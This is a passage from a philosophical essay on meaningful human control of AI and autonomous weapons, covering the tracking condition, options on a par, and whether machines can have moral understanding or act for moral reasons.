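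This argument convincingly explains where the condition comes from, but Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that it always gives designers good advice. Suppose a gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he intends to gamble away his child's college fund. He has strong normative reasons not to go, but it is unclear whether his car should refuse. One could answer that respect for people's choices is a normative reason for the car to comply. This would save Veluwenkamp's reading, but the car would then have to weigh the father's freedom against the child's future.

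### Reasons that belong to nobody in particular

Normative reasons create a further problem, which depends on whether the reasons are agent-relative or agent-neutral. If I should visit a woman in hospital because she is my mother, my reason is agent-relative, since it includes my relation to her. If I should visit her because the visit would produce a certain amount of happiness, my reason is agent-neutral, and anyone who could produce the same happiness shares it. All moral reasons are agent-neutral under classical utilitarianism, on which everyone should maximise happiness. The same is true under many other versions of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results.

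Veluwenkamp's argument runs as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important part in telling us this.
3. If all normative reasons are agent-neutral, the tracking condition cannot play that part.
4. The account is therefore incompatible with every theory on which all normative reasons are agent-neutral.

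The first premise reflects the purpose of the idea. Suppose a rule counted a drone as under control whenever it minimised casualties. The rule might describe a worthy aim, but it would not help anyone find the person responsible if the drone killed someone unjustly. Veluwenkamp based the second premise on what supporters of the account had written. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, for example, say that identifying whose reasons a system responds to helps determine who is in control of it.

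To see why the third premise holds, suppose a car responds to the suffering that a collision would cause a pedestrian. According to a utilitarian, this suffering gives the driver, the designer and the transport minister the same reason to avoid the collision. If the car tracks that reason, it tracks the reasons of all three people, so the tracking doesn't single out any one of them. Motivating reasons don't have this problem, because a desire always belongs to a particular person.

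The conclusion is awkward for a framework that engineers and governments are supposed to share, because they would have to reject utilitarianism before using the tracking condition to assign responsibility.

### Three ways forward

Veluwenkamp saw three possible responses, one of which is for supporters of the account to insist that the relevant reasons are agent-relative. He thought this unattractive because so many moral theories disagree with it. Baum and colleagues have since defended a version based on social roles. The research leader must protect unpublished work because she belongs to an institution with a confidentiality rule, and must make time for students because she supervises them. They argue that such reasons are agent-relative "by construction", even if the rules ultimately rest on reasons that everyone shares. They accept that this limits the framework to cases where someone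 has a suitable role.

The reply works well for a secretary agent with one principal. It is less helpful for the car, because the driver, the designer and the minister all have roles that require them to protect pedestrians. To decide who is responsible for a collision, we would have to ask what each role required and what each person could have known, and these questions already arise under the tracing condition.

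Supporters could instead say that tracking concerns motivating reasons. Utilitarians could accept this, and it fits the verdict on the unlawful commander. But supporters could then no longer appeal to Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory denies that acting on one's strongest desire is enough for control. They would also need a new argument that a machine's obedience makes its user responsible. And it would be strange to call a machine better controlled in a moral sense because it carried out a bad plan more faithfully.

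Veluwenkamp preferred to give up the second premise. Tracking would then require a system to respond to the normative reasons and facts that matter, whoever the reasons belong to, and tracing alone would determine who is responsible. This is the most convincing of the three, because tracing was already better suited to identifying people. It changes the verdict on the unlawful commander, whose weapon now fails the tracking condition. She is still responsible, because she understood the weapon and her own position. A system can therefore be outside meaningful human control without a responsibility gap.

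This solution also weakens the connection between tracking and human control. Suppose a weapon refused every wrongful order and carried out every rightful one. It would track normative reasons perfectly, even if its commanders constantly gave wrongful orders and could not make it obey. It is debatable whether this counts as human control. Supporters might say that the weapon does what its commanders have most reason to want, but that would hardly satisfy people who want humans to make the decisions in war.

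### When reasons do not favour one option

All of these proposals assume that the relevant reasons, once identified, point to something the machine should do. Kozlovski argues that they often don't. He draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Good reasons support each career, but they may neither make one better nor make the two exactly equal.

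The small-improvement test shows why such options need not be equal. Suppose the legal career pays slightly more than the person first thought. If the two careers had been exactly equal, law should now be the better choice, but most people would find the decision as open as before. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, applies the test to Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The choice would still be hard if the student learned that he could contribute slightly more to the fight.

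The philosopher Ruth Chang says that such options are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with her, distinguishes these choices from those that are hard only because we lack information or courage. Options can be on a par partly because values such as financial security and artistic excitement are incommensurable, meaning no common unit measures both. Some comparisons are still possible. Kozlovski notes that nobody has a unit of justice, yet an immigration policy that rejects people because of their names is plainly less just than one with fair quotas.

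In Kozlovski's military example, soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages, poor conditions or overlong service, and their commanding officer must decide how to respond. Historically, officers' responses have ranged from negotiating to ordering executions. The decision depends on what the soldiers did, the state of the unit and the timing, and it involves trade-offs, such as the one between deterrence and reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd to suppose that a computer could give each factor a precise weight and calculate the best response, because several responses may be reasonable without any one of them being best.

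He directs this objection at Veluwenkamp, because the reasons that fail to settle the matter are normative. He also directs it at the proximity scale, which he takes to assign each reason a score. This second criticism is partly unfair, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and ranking reasons by distance does not require a common unit of importance. But their policy still gives no answer when the conflicting reasons are equally distal, as deterrence and reconciliation may well be.

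Common methods of building AI systems make such cases hard to detect. Wang points out that many systems combine several objectives into a single weighted score. One option must then score higher or the two must tie, so the system cannot represent options that are neither better, worse nor equal. Other systems list every option that cannot be improved in one respect without getting worse in another. That list is too long, because it would include both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, and hardly anyone finds that choice hard. Wang treats large language models separately, since they can at least output text saying that a choice is hard.

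Options on a par also complicate the two-part measure of tracking described earlier, under which a system's behaviour should change whenever a relevant factor changes. Higher pay is relevant to choosing a career, but it need not change which career a person should choose. A system that switched its recommendation from playing the clarinet to practising law after a tiny rise in lawyers' pay would be more sensitive to pay than the reasons justify.

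Tracking may still be possible in such cases, because the reasons may rule some options out. In the mutiny, they might exclude executing soldiers who had only complained about their pay. A computer that excluded such responses and left the remaining choice to the officer would be responding to all the guidance the reasons provide. Kozlovski mentions a proposal that AI systems should make no recommendation in such situations, but worries that the systems would be of limited use if the situations are common. On a minority view, which Wang rejects, hard choices always have a best option and we don't know which it is. If so, there would be something definite to track, though people could not easily test whether a machine was tracking it.

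Chang thinks people can settle such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to choose it. In *Human in the Loop!*, she welcomes help from machines with career choices and even questions of public policy. But on her theory, a machine that picked a career for someone would take away an opportunity for that person to decide who to be, rather than find an answer the person had missed.

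### What each reading asks of a machine

The least demanding reading requires a machine to follow its user's immediate wishes. A car with working brakes and steering can do this, and so can the unlawful commander's weapon. Following a user's longer-term plans is harder, because the machine must detect when a command conflicts with a plan, as Lucy's car did. But it doesn't have to assess whether the plan is good, and its makers can check its performance by asking users what they wanted.

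Makers can also tell a machine which reasons to follow. *CARE Drive* (2026) evaluates driving models that use images and text by checking whether their decisions respond systematically to explicitly stated human reasons. Passing would show that a model can act on reasons it is given, but not that it can find an important reason nobody mentioned.

A system that tracks normative reasons must act correctly even when its user is wrong. This is sometimes easy. A car that brakes for a pedestrian its driver has not seen responds to a normative reason, and it needs only a good detector and a rule its engineers worked out in advance. John's car corrects a moral failing rather than a factual mistake, but it also relies on a rule that people had already written.

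The difficulty arises when no suitable rule exists or when following the rule would be wrong. Suppose John is driving a badly bleeding passenger to hospital, and other people are already helping at the wreck. The duty to stop is no longer enough to determine what he should do. If his car has no instructions for such a case, it must respond to the fact that the passenger's life now matters more. A car that tracked only John's wishes would drive on to the hospital, which happens to be right, but it would also have driven past the wreck when he merely wanted to get home.

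## What moral understanding is and how it differs from reliable response

A self-driving car that passes a wreck because its passenger is bleeding badly may only be adjusting its route to a signal from a heart monitor. A human driver would normally see the passenger's condition as a reason to keep going, act on it, and know why it outweighed the duty to stop. People call all of this responding to a moral reason, but a machine might do only part of it.

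### Four relations to a moral reason

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, describes a man called Aleks who can walk home by a short path, on which he would injure a bystander, or by a longer one, on which he would hurt nobody. The likely injury is a moral reason against the short path. A person or a machine can stand in four different relations to it:

- **Covariation:** behaviour changes when the reason does. A delivery robot with a proximity sensor takes the long path whenever someone is standing on the short one.
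- **Recognising the consideration as a reason:** the agent counts it for or against an action. Aleks sees the injury as an objection to the short path, even if he is in a hurry and takes that path anyway.
- **Acting for the reason:** the consideration is what moves the agent. Aleks takes the long path because he would hurt someone on the short one. If he took it to pass the bakery, he would do the right thing for some other reason.
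- **Understanding why it is a reason:** the agent grasps why the consideration counts, well enough to apply the grounds to new cases. Aleks can explain what is wrong with injuring someone to save a few minutes, and he sees the same objection to speeding past a school.

Semler also mentions noticing, which can fail separately. Someone may know that causing pain is wrong but be bad at reading faces, and so keep hurting people without realising it. Their behaviour does not covary with the reason, even though they recognise it whenever somebody points it out. The delivery robot is the opposite case, because its behaviour covaries with the reason without any recognition.

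Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven used a thermometer to illustrate tracking, but its reading only covaries with the temperature. Suppose we connect it to a heater in a nursery, so that the heater comes on whenever the babies would otherwise be cold. The heater's behaviour then covaries with a moral reason for heating the room. But the parents are the ones acting for that reason, because they installed the heater out of care for the babies. The heater does not weigh the cold against anything, and it would also heat the room if it were empty.

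### Receptivity and reactivity

The tracking condition draws on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which had to settle how responsive to reasons a person must be to have control. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, a paper about autism, explains their answer with two shoplifters. The first knows that stealing is wrong and could resist the temptation, but steals anyway. A theory that required people to act on every sufficient reason would excuse this shoplifter, who is plainly responsible. The second could resist only if a teenager were reading a particular novel in the café next door. A theory that required a response in just one possible situation would hold this shoplifter responsible, though such a strange pattern hardly amounts to control.

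Fischer and Ravizza avoid both results by setting separate standards for recognising reasons, which they call receptivity, and for acting on them, which they call reactivity. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, quote the full definition, which keeps fixed the kind of mechanism that led to the action and then requires two things:

1. The person would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that makes sense to an observer who knows the person's values and beliefs.
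2. The person would react to at least one sufficient reason to act differently, in at least one possible scenario.

The first requirement is demanding. Suppose Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket to the Super Bowl, but doesn't see a price of $1,001 or $2,000 as a reason not to buy one. Coates and Swenson conclude that he has not understood how the first price was relevant to the decision. Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interview in which an observer asks someone about real and invented situations to find out whether that person's recognition of reasons forms a sensible pattern.

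The second requirement is much easier to meet, because Fischer and Ravizza think that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to act differently can react to any. In an example from Coates and Swenson, Marcia is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as she promised. She knew she should go. She would have left her flat for a million dollars, or if it had been on fire, so she meets the requirement and is responsible to some degree. Coates and Swenson consider her less responsible than Thomas, who broke the same promise to watch a film he liked, and they explain the difference by how far circumstances would have to change before each reacted.

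Critics think this standard of reactivity is too low. *Revising Reasons Reactivity* (2014) discusses one such objection, by the philosopher Alfred Mele, and Michael McKenna has proposed requiring a reaction in more than one scenario. Suppose the agoraphobic described earlier would run out of a burning house. He then reacts to at least one sufficient reason to go outside, so he would seem to have control even when his fear prevents a rescue, which is the opposite of what the example was supposed to show. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that terror at a fire triggers a different mechanism, but it is hard to say when one mechanism ends and another begins.

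Fischer and Ravizza set a high standard for recognising reasons and a very low one for reacting to them. The tracking condition reverses this, since a machine must change its behaviour across many situations but need not recognise anything. One defence of the reversal is that we can blame a person who saw a reason and ignored it, so a low standard for reacting still leaves somebody to hold responsible. We cannot sensibly blame a machine, and the people it affects are protected only if it behaves as it should. But this defence is a new argument that does not follow from Fischer and Ravizza's theory.

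The imaginary interview also has a weakness, because its questions describe situations that people would have to think of by themselves in real life. In a study by Peterson and Bowler, discussed in *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, participants answered questions about what would have happened if some event had not occurred, and predicted where a character with a false belief would look for an object. Among those who answered the "what if" questions correctly, 44% of the autistic participants passed the false-belief test, compared with 76% of a control group. Peterson and Bowler suggested that the false-belief test was harder because participants had to come up with the imagined situation themselves.

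The paper then argues that some autistic people could meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions without being responsible for everything they do. The tasks it relies on had nothing to do with morality, so they are weak evidence for this claim, and the paper also reports that autistic people distinguish moral rules from conventions as well as other people do. The tasks better support a more modest conclusion, that someone can answer well when asked about a reason and still fail to think of it unprompted.

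### Being one's own moral compass

A person can recognise a reason without understanding it. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys meat but has begun to have doubts about eating it. Instead of thinking the matter through, she asks a friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong. The friend is usually reliable, so Eleanor believes her.

Suppose the friend is right, and that eating meat is wrong because farming makes animals suffer. Hills's account of 2009 treats understanding as a set of abilities. If Eleanor understood why eating meat is wrong, she could do the following:

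1. Follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong.
2. Explain this in her own words.
3. Conclude from the animals' suffering that eating meat is wrong, or probably wrong.
4. Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason in another case, such as eggs from caged hens.
5. Give the animals' suffering as the explanation when told only that eating meat is wrong.
6. Find the right explanation in a similar case when told only the verdict.

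Eleanor may know that eating meat is wrong without being able to do most of these things. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, points out that she might not even conclude that eating chicken is wrong. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's distinction between a person who is "her own moral compass" and one who merely has access to a compass. The two could behave identically for years, but they would differ when a new question came up in the adviser's absence or when the adviser was wrong.

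It is less clear what is bad about relying on advice that happens to be sound. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, considers several explanations, including that people ought to use moral understanding when they make judgments and that relying on others may damage their character. But advice can also help someone understand. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* argues that this happens when testimony is cooperative rather than deferential. For example, Eleanor's friend could have gone through the reasons with her and answered her objections.

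Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, rejects Hills's list of abilities as too narrow and defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong. People sometimes know that an action is wrong without being able to say why, and on Hills's account they would count as having less understanding because they are inarticulate. Sliwa also thinks Hills's account neglects what people learn from their own experience. These are reasonable objections where human beings are concerned, but Sliwa's broader definition makes it harder to distinguish someone who understands from someone who has a reliable source of verdicts. Hills's list is more useful for making that distinction because it requires a person to connect verdicts with the grounds for them.

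### Four hard cases

The four relations come apart in real and fictional cases, though some of the verdicts in this table are open to dispute.

| | Behaviour covaries | Recognises the reason | Acts for the reason | Understands it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer connected to a heater | Yes | No | No | No |
| Huckleberry Finn, as Arpaly reads him | Yes, towards Jim | Not as a moral reason | Yes | No |
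| Psychopath who can state moral rules | Unreliably | Disputed | Rarely | Disputed |
| Official who follows good rules blindly | Where the rules fit | Not necessarily | No | No |

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up among slave owners and believes he is helping to steal Jim from his owner. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he gets the chance he cannot bring himself to do it, and he blames himself for being weak.

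The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck deserves praise. In a passage quoted in *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021), she holds that people are praiseworthy for a right action when their reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has spent enough time with Jim to see him as a person with hopes and fears like his own, and this stops him from returning Jim to slavery. Jim's being a person is also what makes returning him wrong. Huck therefore acts for a moral reason without recognising it as one.

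One could object that Huck is soft-hearted and would have protected any friend, even one fleeing a fair punishment. In that case his behaviour would depend on friendship, which here happens to coincide with what is right. Even if Arpaly is correct, Huck has very little moral understanding. He would give the wrong explanation of what he did, and he might hand over a runaway he didn't know.

Huck is nevertheless the best human example of someone who responds to a moral reason without making the corresponding moral judgment. Gudmunsen goes further and imagines a person who cannot speak and has no concepts for the reasons involved, but who reliably does right out of sympathy or by skilfully imitating others. Gudmunsen counts this as responding to moral reasons. The case is stronger for sympathy, which depends on how other people are faring, than for imitation, since someone who imitated others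 in Huck's town would have learned to return runaways.

According to Véliz, psychopaths can report what other people consider right and wrong but feel no conviction about it, nor any guilt or sympathy. Véliz agrees with the philosopher Neil Levy that they do not appreciate moral reasons as moral and so are not full moral agents. Semler suggests that psychopaths might instead understand morality well enough but not care about it, which would make them moral agents, though bad ones. Semler also suggests that their problem might be with governing their own behaviour.

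A psychopath who could only recite moral rules would lack most of the abilities on Hills's list. If he could also explain the rules and correctly apply the reasons behind them to unfamiliar cases, he would count as understanding morality, however little it moved him. Anyone who finds this conclusion unacceptable has a reason to think that understanding involves more than abilities.

Psychopaths are also a problem for the claim that an agent who can react to one reason can react to any other. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that receptivity depends on at least two separate systems, and that reactivity must divide in a similar way. If so, a psychopath's quick reaction to the risk of arrest would not show that he could react to a victim's suffering.

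Blind obedience to good rules can look like moral understanding for a long time. Suppose an official pays emergency aid to flooded households if they show proof of address. The rule directs money to people who need it and prevents fraud, so the official's decisions covary with the relevant reasons. Then a family comes in that lost its papers in the flood. An official who understood the rule would look for other evidence, such as a neighbour's word, but one who follows it blindly sends the family home. Semler allows that someone with a rulebook could even recognise moral reasons, give each a weight and act accordingly without understanding them.

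Better rules or more precedents would postpone the failure. Gudmunsen imagines a "Moral Decision Machine" whose database records what people did in moral situations of almost every kind over hundreds of years. In each new situation, the machine finds a past case that was the same in all relevant respects and does what the person did. During a hostage crisis, it would negotiate as an earlier negotiator had. If the crisis changed, it would switch to another case, and might suddenly become more aggressive because the negotiator in that case had been.

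Gudmunsen argues that this machine responds to moral reasons about as well as people do, although it has no emotions and does not use moral principles. Gudmunsen thinks it still isn't responsible for its actions, because it always defers to somebody else's judgment and so is not autonomous. The thesis is less clear about whether the machine has moral understanding. At one point Gudmunsen infers from the quality of its responses that it does, but elsewhere grants that it may be unable to identify or understand the reasons behind those responses. On Hills's account it lacks moral understanding, because it could repeat explanations that people in its database had given but would have nothing to base an answer on in a case unlike any they had faced.

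### Whether understanding requires feeling

In the philosophy of mind, zombies are imaginary creatures physically identical to human beings but without conscious experience. Véliz asks whether they could be moral agents. A moral zombie would give to charity, break promises and apologise just as people do, but feel no guilt, sympathy or pain. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble zombies in some of the tasks they perform, and that neither can understand morality.

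Véliz's argument centres on pain. Suppose you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, and it steps aside. It has never felt pain, so it does not know what you are asking it to spare you. It may have a list that gives pain a large number, but for Véliz this does not amount to valuing anything. People who consider hurting someone can draw on their own experience of pain. They needn't have felt the same pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour, but they need to have felt some pleasure and pain.

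Véliz also draws on David Hume's view that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally. Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy groceries. According to Véliz, the robot is following an instruction, and the woman's aching arms are no reason for it to help, because it has no desires and no idea what aching is like. On this view, caring about a moral reason is part of understanding it, and an unfeeling machine cannot care.

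Semler replies that people know a great deal about pain besides what it feels like. They know that those in pain want it to stop, that pain changes how they behave, and that causing it is generally wrong. None of Hills's six abilities seems to require more than this. People also understand moral matters far beyond their own experience. Nobody can imagine what suffering is like for an octopus, yet we can understand why making one suffer would be wrong. On motivation, Semler argues that desires need not involve feeling, so an unconscious agent could want others to do well and act on that desire.

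Semler imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It can explain why it acted as it did and why this was wrong, and it can offer compensation. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible merely because it does not know how the injury felt.

Véliz can answer that we extend to the octopus what we know from our own pain. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are all conscious, and that the case for understanding without any consciousness is partly speculative. But Semler is right that Véliz's side needs an explanation. It would have to show why knowing that pain is bad is not enough for understanding, and how having felt pain helps a person understand wrongs that need not hurt, such as rigging an election. Véliz's argument is much more convincing for cruelty than for fairness or honesty.

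Gudmunsen argues against a consciousness condition on different grounds. People have good evidence that other humans are conscious but cannot tell whether many non-humans are. They therefore cannot use consciousness to judge which non-humans are moral agents, and a concept should not include a condition that nobody can apply. Insisting on the condition anyway would unfairly favour humans. Gudmunsen also thinks zombie stories beg the question, because people's reactions to them reflect what they already believe about feeling and morality. The same objection applies to Semler's repentant zombie.

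This argument is about whom we should call a moral agent, and it does less to show what understanding is. If understanding cruelty requires having felt pain, our inability to detect feeling in a machine would leave us unsure whether it understood cruelty, but would not show that feeling was unnecessary.

Others think machines lack something social. Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that responsible agents take part in a practice of giving and asking for reasons, in which they make commitments that others are entitled to challenge. Battaglia reads Fischer and Ravizza the same way, pointing to their requirement that people take responsibility for the mechanism they act on. Producing a justification on request does not commit a machine to anything. This is a plausible reason to deny that machines are accountable,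 but it doesn't show that they couldn't grasp why an action is wrong.

Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build and use them will escape blame. The tracking condition does not create this risk in the same way, because it leaves responsibility with people. Someone could therefore accept everything Véliz says about zombies and still ask whether a machine's behaviour covaries with moral reasons.

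How we settle the dispute affects what we could learn by testing a machine. Suppose the woman with the groceries tells the robot that her doctor wants her to carry heavy bags to strengthen her arms. If moral understanding consists of abilities, a robot that leaves the bags with her and can explain why has shown a little of it, and engineers can test the robot on many more such cases. If understanding also requires having felt an aching arm, no number of correct responses would show that the robot understands.

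## The argument that AI cannot respond to moral reasons

Some critics think they already know how any such test would end. They hold that machines have no moral understanding, and that without it a machine cannot respond to a moral reason at all. Together, their claims yield this argument:

1. A system is under meaningful human control only if it responds to the relevant human moral reasons.
2. Nothing can respond to moral reasons without moral understanding.
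3. No present or foreseeable AI system has moral understanding.
4. Therefore, no such system, left to decide by itself, is under meaningful human control.

The conclusion must be limited to AI systems left to decide by themselves, because a person can supply the understanding that a tool lacks. For example, a person firing a rifle can respond to any moral reason, even though the rifle understands nothing.

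None of the writers discussed here defends every step of the argument. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven assert the first premise but not the second, since they wrote that a system doesn't need a general capacity for moral understanding. They also judged that the weapons of 2018 failed the tracking condition because of how those weapons performed, not because they lacked moral understanding.

The second and third premises come mainly from philosophers writing about war. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue that acting for a reason requires mental states that machines lack. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life. In both papers, the philosophers defend the claim that there is something wrong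 with letting autonomous weapons choose whom to kill. Neither paper is about control, and the claim could be true even of a weapon that its commander controlled perfectly.

Robbins (2021), in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism*, comes closest to making the full argument, because he discusses the tracking condition and also denies that machines can be moral agents. But his conclusion is about which tasks people should give to machines, and he does not claim to prove that no machine could meet the condition.

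### Control as a capacity of the machine

Robbins's Delft dissertation sorts proposals for meaningful human control into two groups. Human-centred proposals give a person a role, such as approving each output before it takes effect. Technology-centred proposals place requirements on the algorithm. Robbins counts Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account as technology-centred, along with machine ethics and software that explains its outputs.

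He illustrates tracking with a program that labels someone a terrorist for repeatedly downloading an extremist magazine and searching for ways to avoid surveillance. A human analyst might reach the same conclusion, but would drop it after learning that the person was writing a doctoral thesis on counter-terrorism. A program that tracks moral reasons would also change its output.

In 2023 Robbins went further and asked what the word "human" means in "meaningful human control". It could refer to the person who has control or describe a style of control. Chess commentators, for instance, call some moves human and others engine moves, regardless of who plays them. Robbins read the tracking condition in the stylistic sense. On this reading, control lies in the machine's verified capacity to respond to reasons as people do, which it could have without any person taking part in a particular decision.

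On this reading, meeting the condition is a task for machine ethics, the attempt to build moral reasoning into machines. Robbins mentioned several objections to this field, including the claim that machines cannot value anything and so cannot act for moral reasons. He did not try to settle the debate, but said he was inclined to think that this sort of control is neither possible nor desirable.

His case against its desirability is in a chapter of the dissertation that he wrote with the ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe. They examine seven reasons that machine ethicists have given for their project:

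- Machines will inevitably take on roles that require moral reasoning.
- They need moral reasoning to avoid harming people.
- They are so complex that they will act unpredictably in new situations, and moral reasoning would keep those actions ethical.
- The public will not trust them without it.
- It would prevent people from using them for immoral purposes.
- Machines would be better at moral reasoning than people are.
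- Trying to build such machines would teach us about human morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject all seven reasons without assuming that moral machines are impossible. Some of the reasons support good engineering more than they support moral reasoning. A lift door that reopens when it touches someone needs no moral reasoning to prevent injuries or win people's trust. The appeal to complexity is more serious, because engineers cannot plan for every situation. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that moral reasoning would add another layer to an already complex machine, making it harder to predict and control.

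Robbins also doubts that anyone could confirm that a machine reasons well about morality. Reasonable people disagree about moral verdicts in a way that chess players don't disagree about checkmate, so anyone who builds ethics into a machine has to take a side. He and van Wynsberghe recommend a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills. Robbins describes machine ethics as giving up on the problem of human control instead of solving it.

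This is a reasonable case against advertising robots as moral reasoners, but a weaker one against the tracking condition. The seven reasons do not include keeping people responsible for what machines do, which is the reason that matters to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. A machine can also track a moral reason without reasoning about morality. The program in Robbins's example could meet the condition just by treating enrolment on a relevant doctorate as evidence of an innocent purpose. Tracking begins to seem to require machine ethics only when nobody can list the relevant features in advance.

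### Whether morality can be written down

Purves and colleagues argue, in the first of their two objections to autonomous weapons, that moral judgement is not codifiable, meaning that no set of rules could guide someone to the right action in every situation without further judgement. If a machine can only apply rules, it cannot do what a morally competent person does.

Philosophers with very different moral theories accept some version of this claim. Particularists think that general moral principles are at best useless. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill wrote that people cannot frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. Kantians recognise a duty to help others that leaves open whom to help and how much. W. D. Ross, who listed several basic duties, thought that when they conflict a person can only study the situation and form a considered opinion. Even those who believe in moral principles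 therefore think that applying them takes judgement.

The objection works well against a machine whose programmers write down its moral rules. Such a machine is like the official who turned away the flooded family, who had a good rule but no judgement. Semler replies that the fault lies in this way of programming machines. A system doesn't have to follow a moral rulebook just because it is a machine or lacks consciousness.

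Most current AI systems learn from examples. Robbins describes machine learning as a process in which the system works out a reliable method for turning inputs into outputs from a large number of samples, without programmers specifying that method. He mentions the sorting of newly hatched chicks by sex, which is hard to tell at that age. People can learn this skill from examples and corrections without being able to state a rule for it, and so can a machine. If moral judgement is a skill of this sort, a machine may be able to learn it even though nobody can write it down.

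A trained network follows rules in the sense that it is a program, but in that sense the claim that rules cannot capture moral judgement is far stronger than anything Mill or Ross defended. They denied that people could write down rules that would spare others the need to think. Their argument does not carry over to what a network with billions of adjustable numbers could approximate, which they did not address.

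A network that learns from examples may learn to rely on the wrong feature, like the classifier that looked for snow, and people who disagree about morality will label the examples differently. Learning from examples also makes it harder to find out what the network is responding to, and the tracking condition requires evidence of this.

Robbins raises a puzzle about explanations that seems to apply to tracking too. Suppose a program explains why it labelled someone a terrorist. An analyst who has to check that the explanation is acceptable must already know which considerations should count. But Robbins argues that if people know that, they could write an ordinary program that applies those considerations, and they don't need machine learning. Similarly, anyone who tests a system for tracking must know which changes ought to alter its behaviour.

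The claim that morality cannot be codified offers a way out of this puzzle. If it is true, people can judge particular cases well without being able to state a general rule, so they could check a system's verdicts case by case even though they could never have written the system themselves. If it is false, the puzzle remains, but engineers can write down the moral rules and the objection that morality cannot be codified fails. A critic therefore cannot easily use both the puzzle and that objection.

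Checking case by case works only where people can eventually recognise a right answer. Robbins pointed out in 2023 that they cannot do this for some outputs. Once the authorities lock up a person labelled high-risk by a program, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed another crime.

### Acting for the right reasons

The second objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. They imagine a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and joins a just war to kill its members, but obeys the laws of war. They also imagine a sociopath who obeys them too and is unmoved by the harm he does. Each may do exactly what a decent soldier would, yet most people would be uneasy about sending either to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting such people.

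Purves and colleagues explain the unease by saying that those who kill in war should do so for the right reasons, which a machine cannot do because it cannot act for reasons at all. Philosophers usually understand acting for a reason in one of two ways: a suitable belief and desire cause the action, or the agent takes some consideration to count in favour of it. Purves and colleagues argue that machines lack the desires and attitudes that these accounts require. An autonomous weapon is thus closer to the sociopath than to the racist, since it has neither good nor bad motives.

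This argument has the odd consequence that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians is open to an objection that does not apply to an ordinary landmine, which makes no choice and kills whoever steps on it. The discriminating mine would choose whom to kill, and would do so without the right reasons. Purves and colleagues accept this consequence, but answer that their objection is only one consideration among others, and that sparing civilians could outweigh it.

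Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to develop the original argument, identify another weakness in it. A machine that cannot act for the right reasons also cannot act for the wrong ones, so if most soldiers killed out of hatred, a concern for motives might favour replacing them with machines.

Semler disputes the claim that machines could not act for reasons. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but need not feel anything about it. If desires need not involve feeling either, an agent without consciousness could act for a moral reason. This shows at most that such an agent is possible. Whether a particular machine has beliefs and desires depends on its states and how they interact, and a system that outputs the words "I want to help" might have neither.

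Purves and colleagues apply their objection even to an imagined machine that behaves just as a good soldier would in every situation. Its behaviour covaries perfectly with moral reasons. If the tracking condition requires only covariation, the machine meets it, whatever its motives or lack of them.

A critic could insist that "respond" means acting for a reason. That would make it more plausible that responding takes moral understanding, although Huckleberry Finn might still be a counterexample. But the first premise would then differ from the one Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven defend, and it would need a new argument. A commander's responsibility for a strike seems to depend on the commander's motives and on whether the weapon behaves as it should. It is hard to see why it would also depend on the weapon having motives of its own.

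The critic would do better to claim that understanding is necessary in practice, because a system without it could not keep responding correctly in unfamiliar situations. This would make the argument consistent with the 2018 definition, and it would turn the second premise into a prediction about how well machines can perform, which experiments could refute.

### The value of a human life

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins use a kind of contract to explain why soldiers on opposing sides do not wrong each other when they fight by the rules, even though killing normally violates the victim's rights. By taking on the role, soldiers can be understood as giving up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules. In return, they gain permission to attack those enemies.

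People can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, which takes more than outwardly correct behaviour. A boy who refrains from hitting his brother because he fears punishment is obedient but not yet morally mature. The soldier on the other side must be able to recognise moral rules as moral, and not just as another set of rules like those for games, boating or dress.

According to Skerker and colleagues, a machine cannot do this because it cannot understand what a human life is worth. They argue as follows:

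1. To understand the gravity of killing, one must appreciate how much another person's life matters to that person.
2. One can appreciate this only if one's own life matters to oneself.
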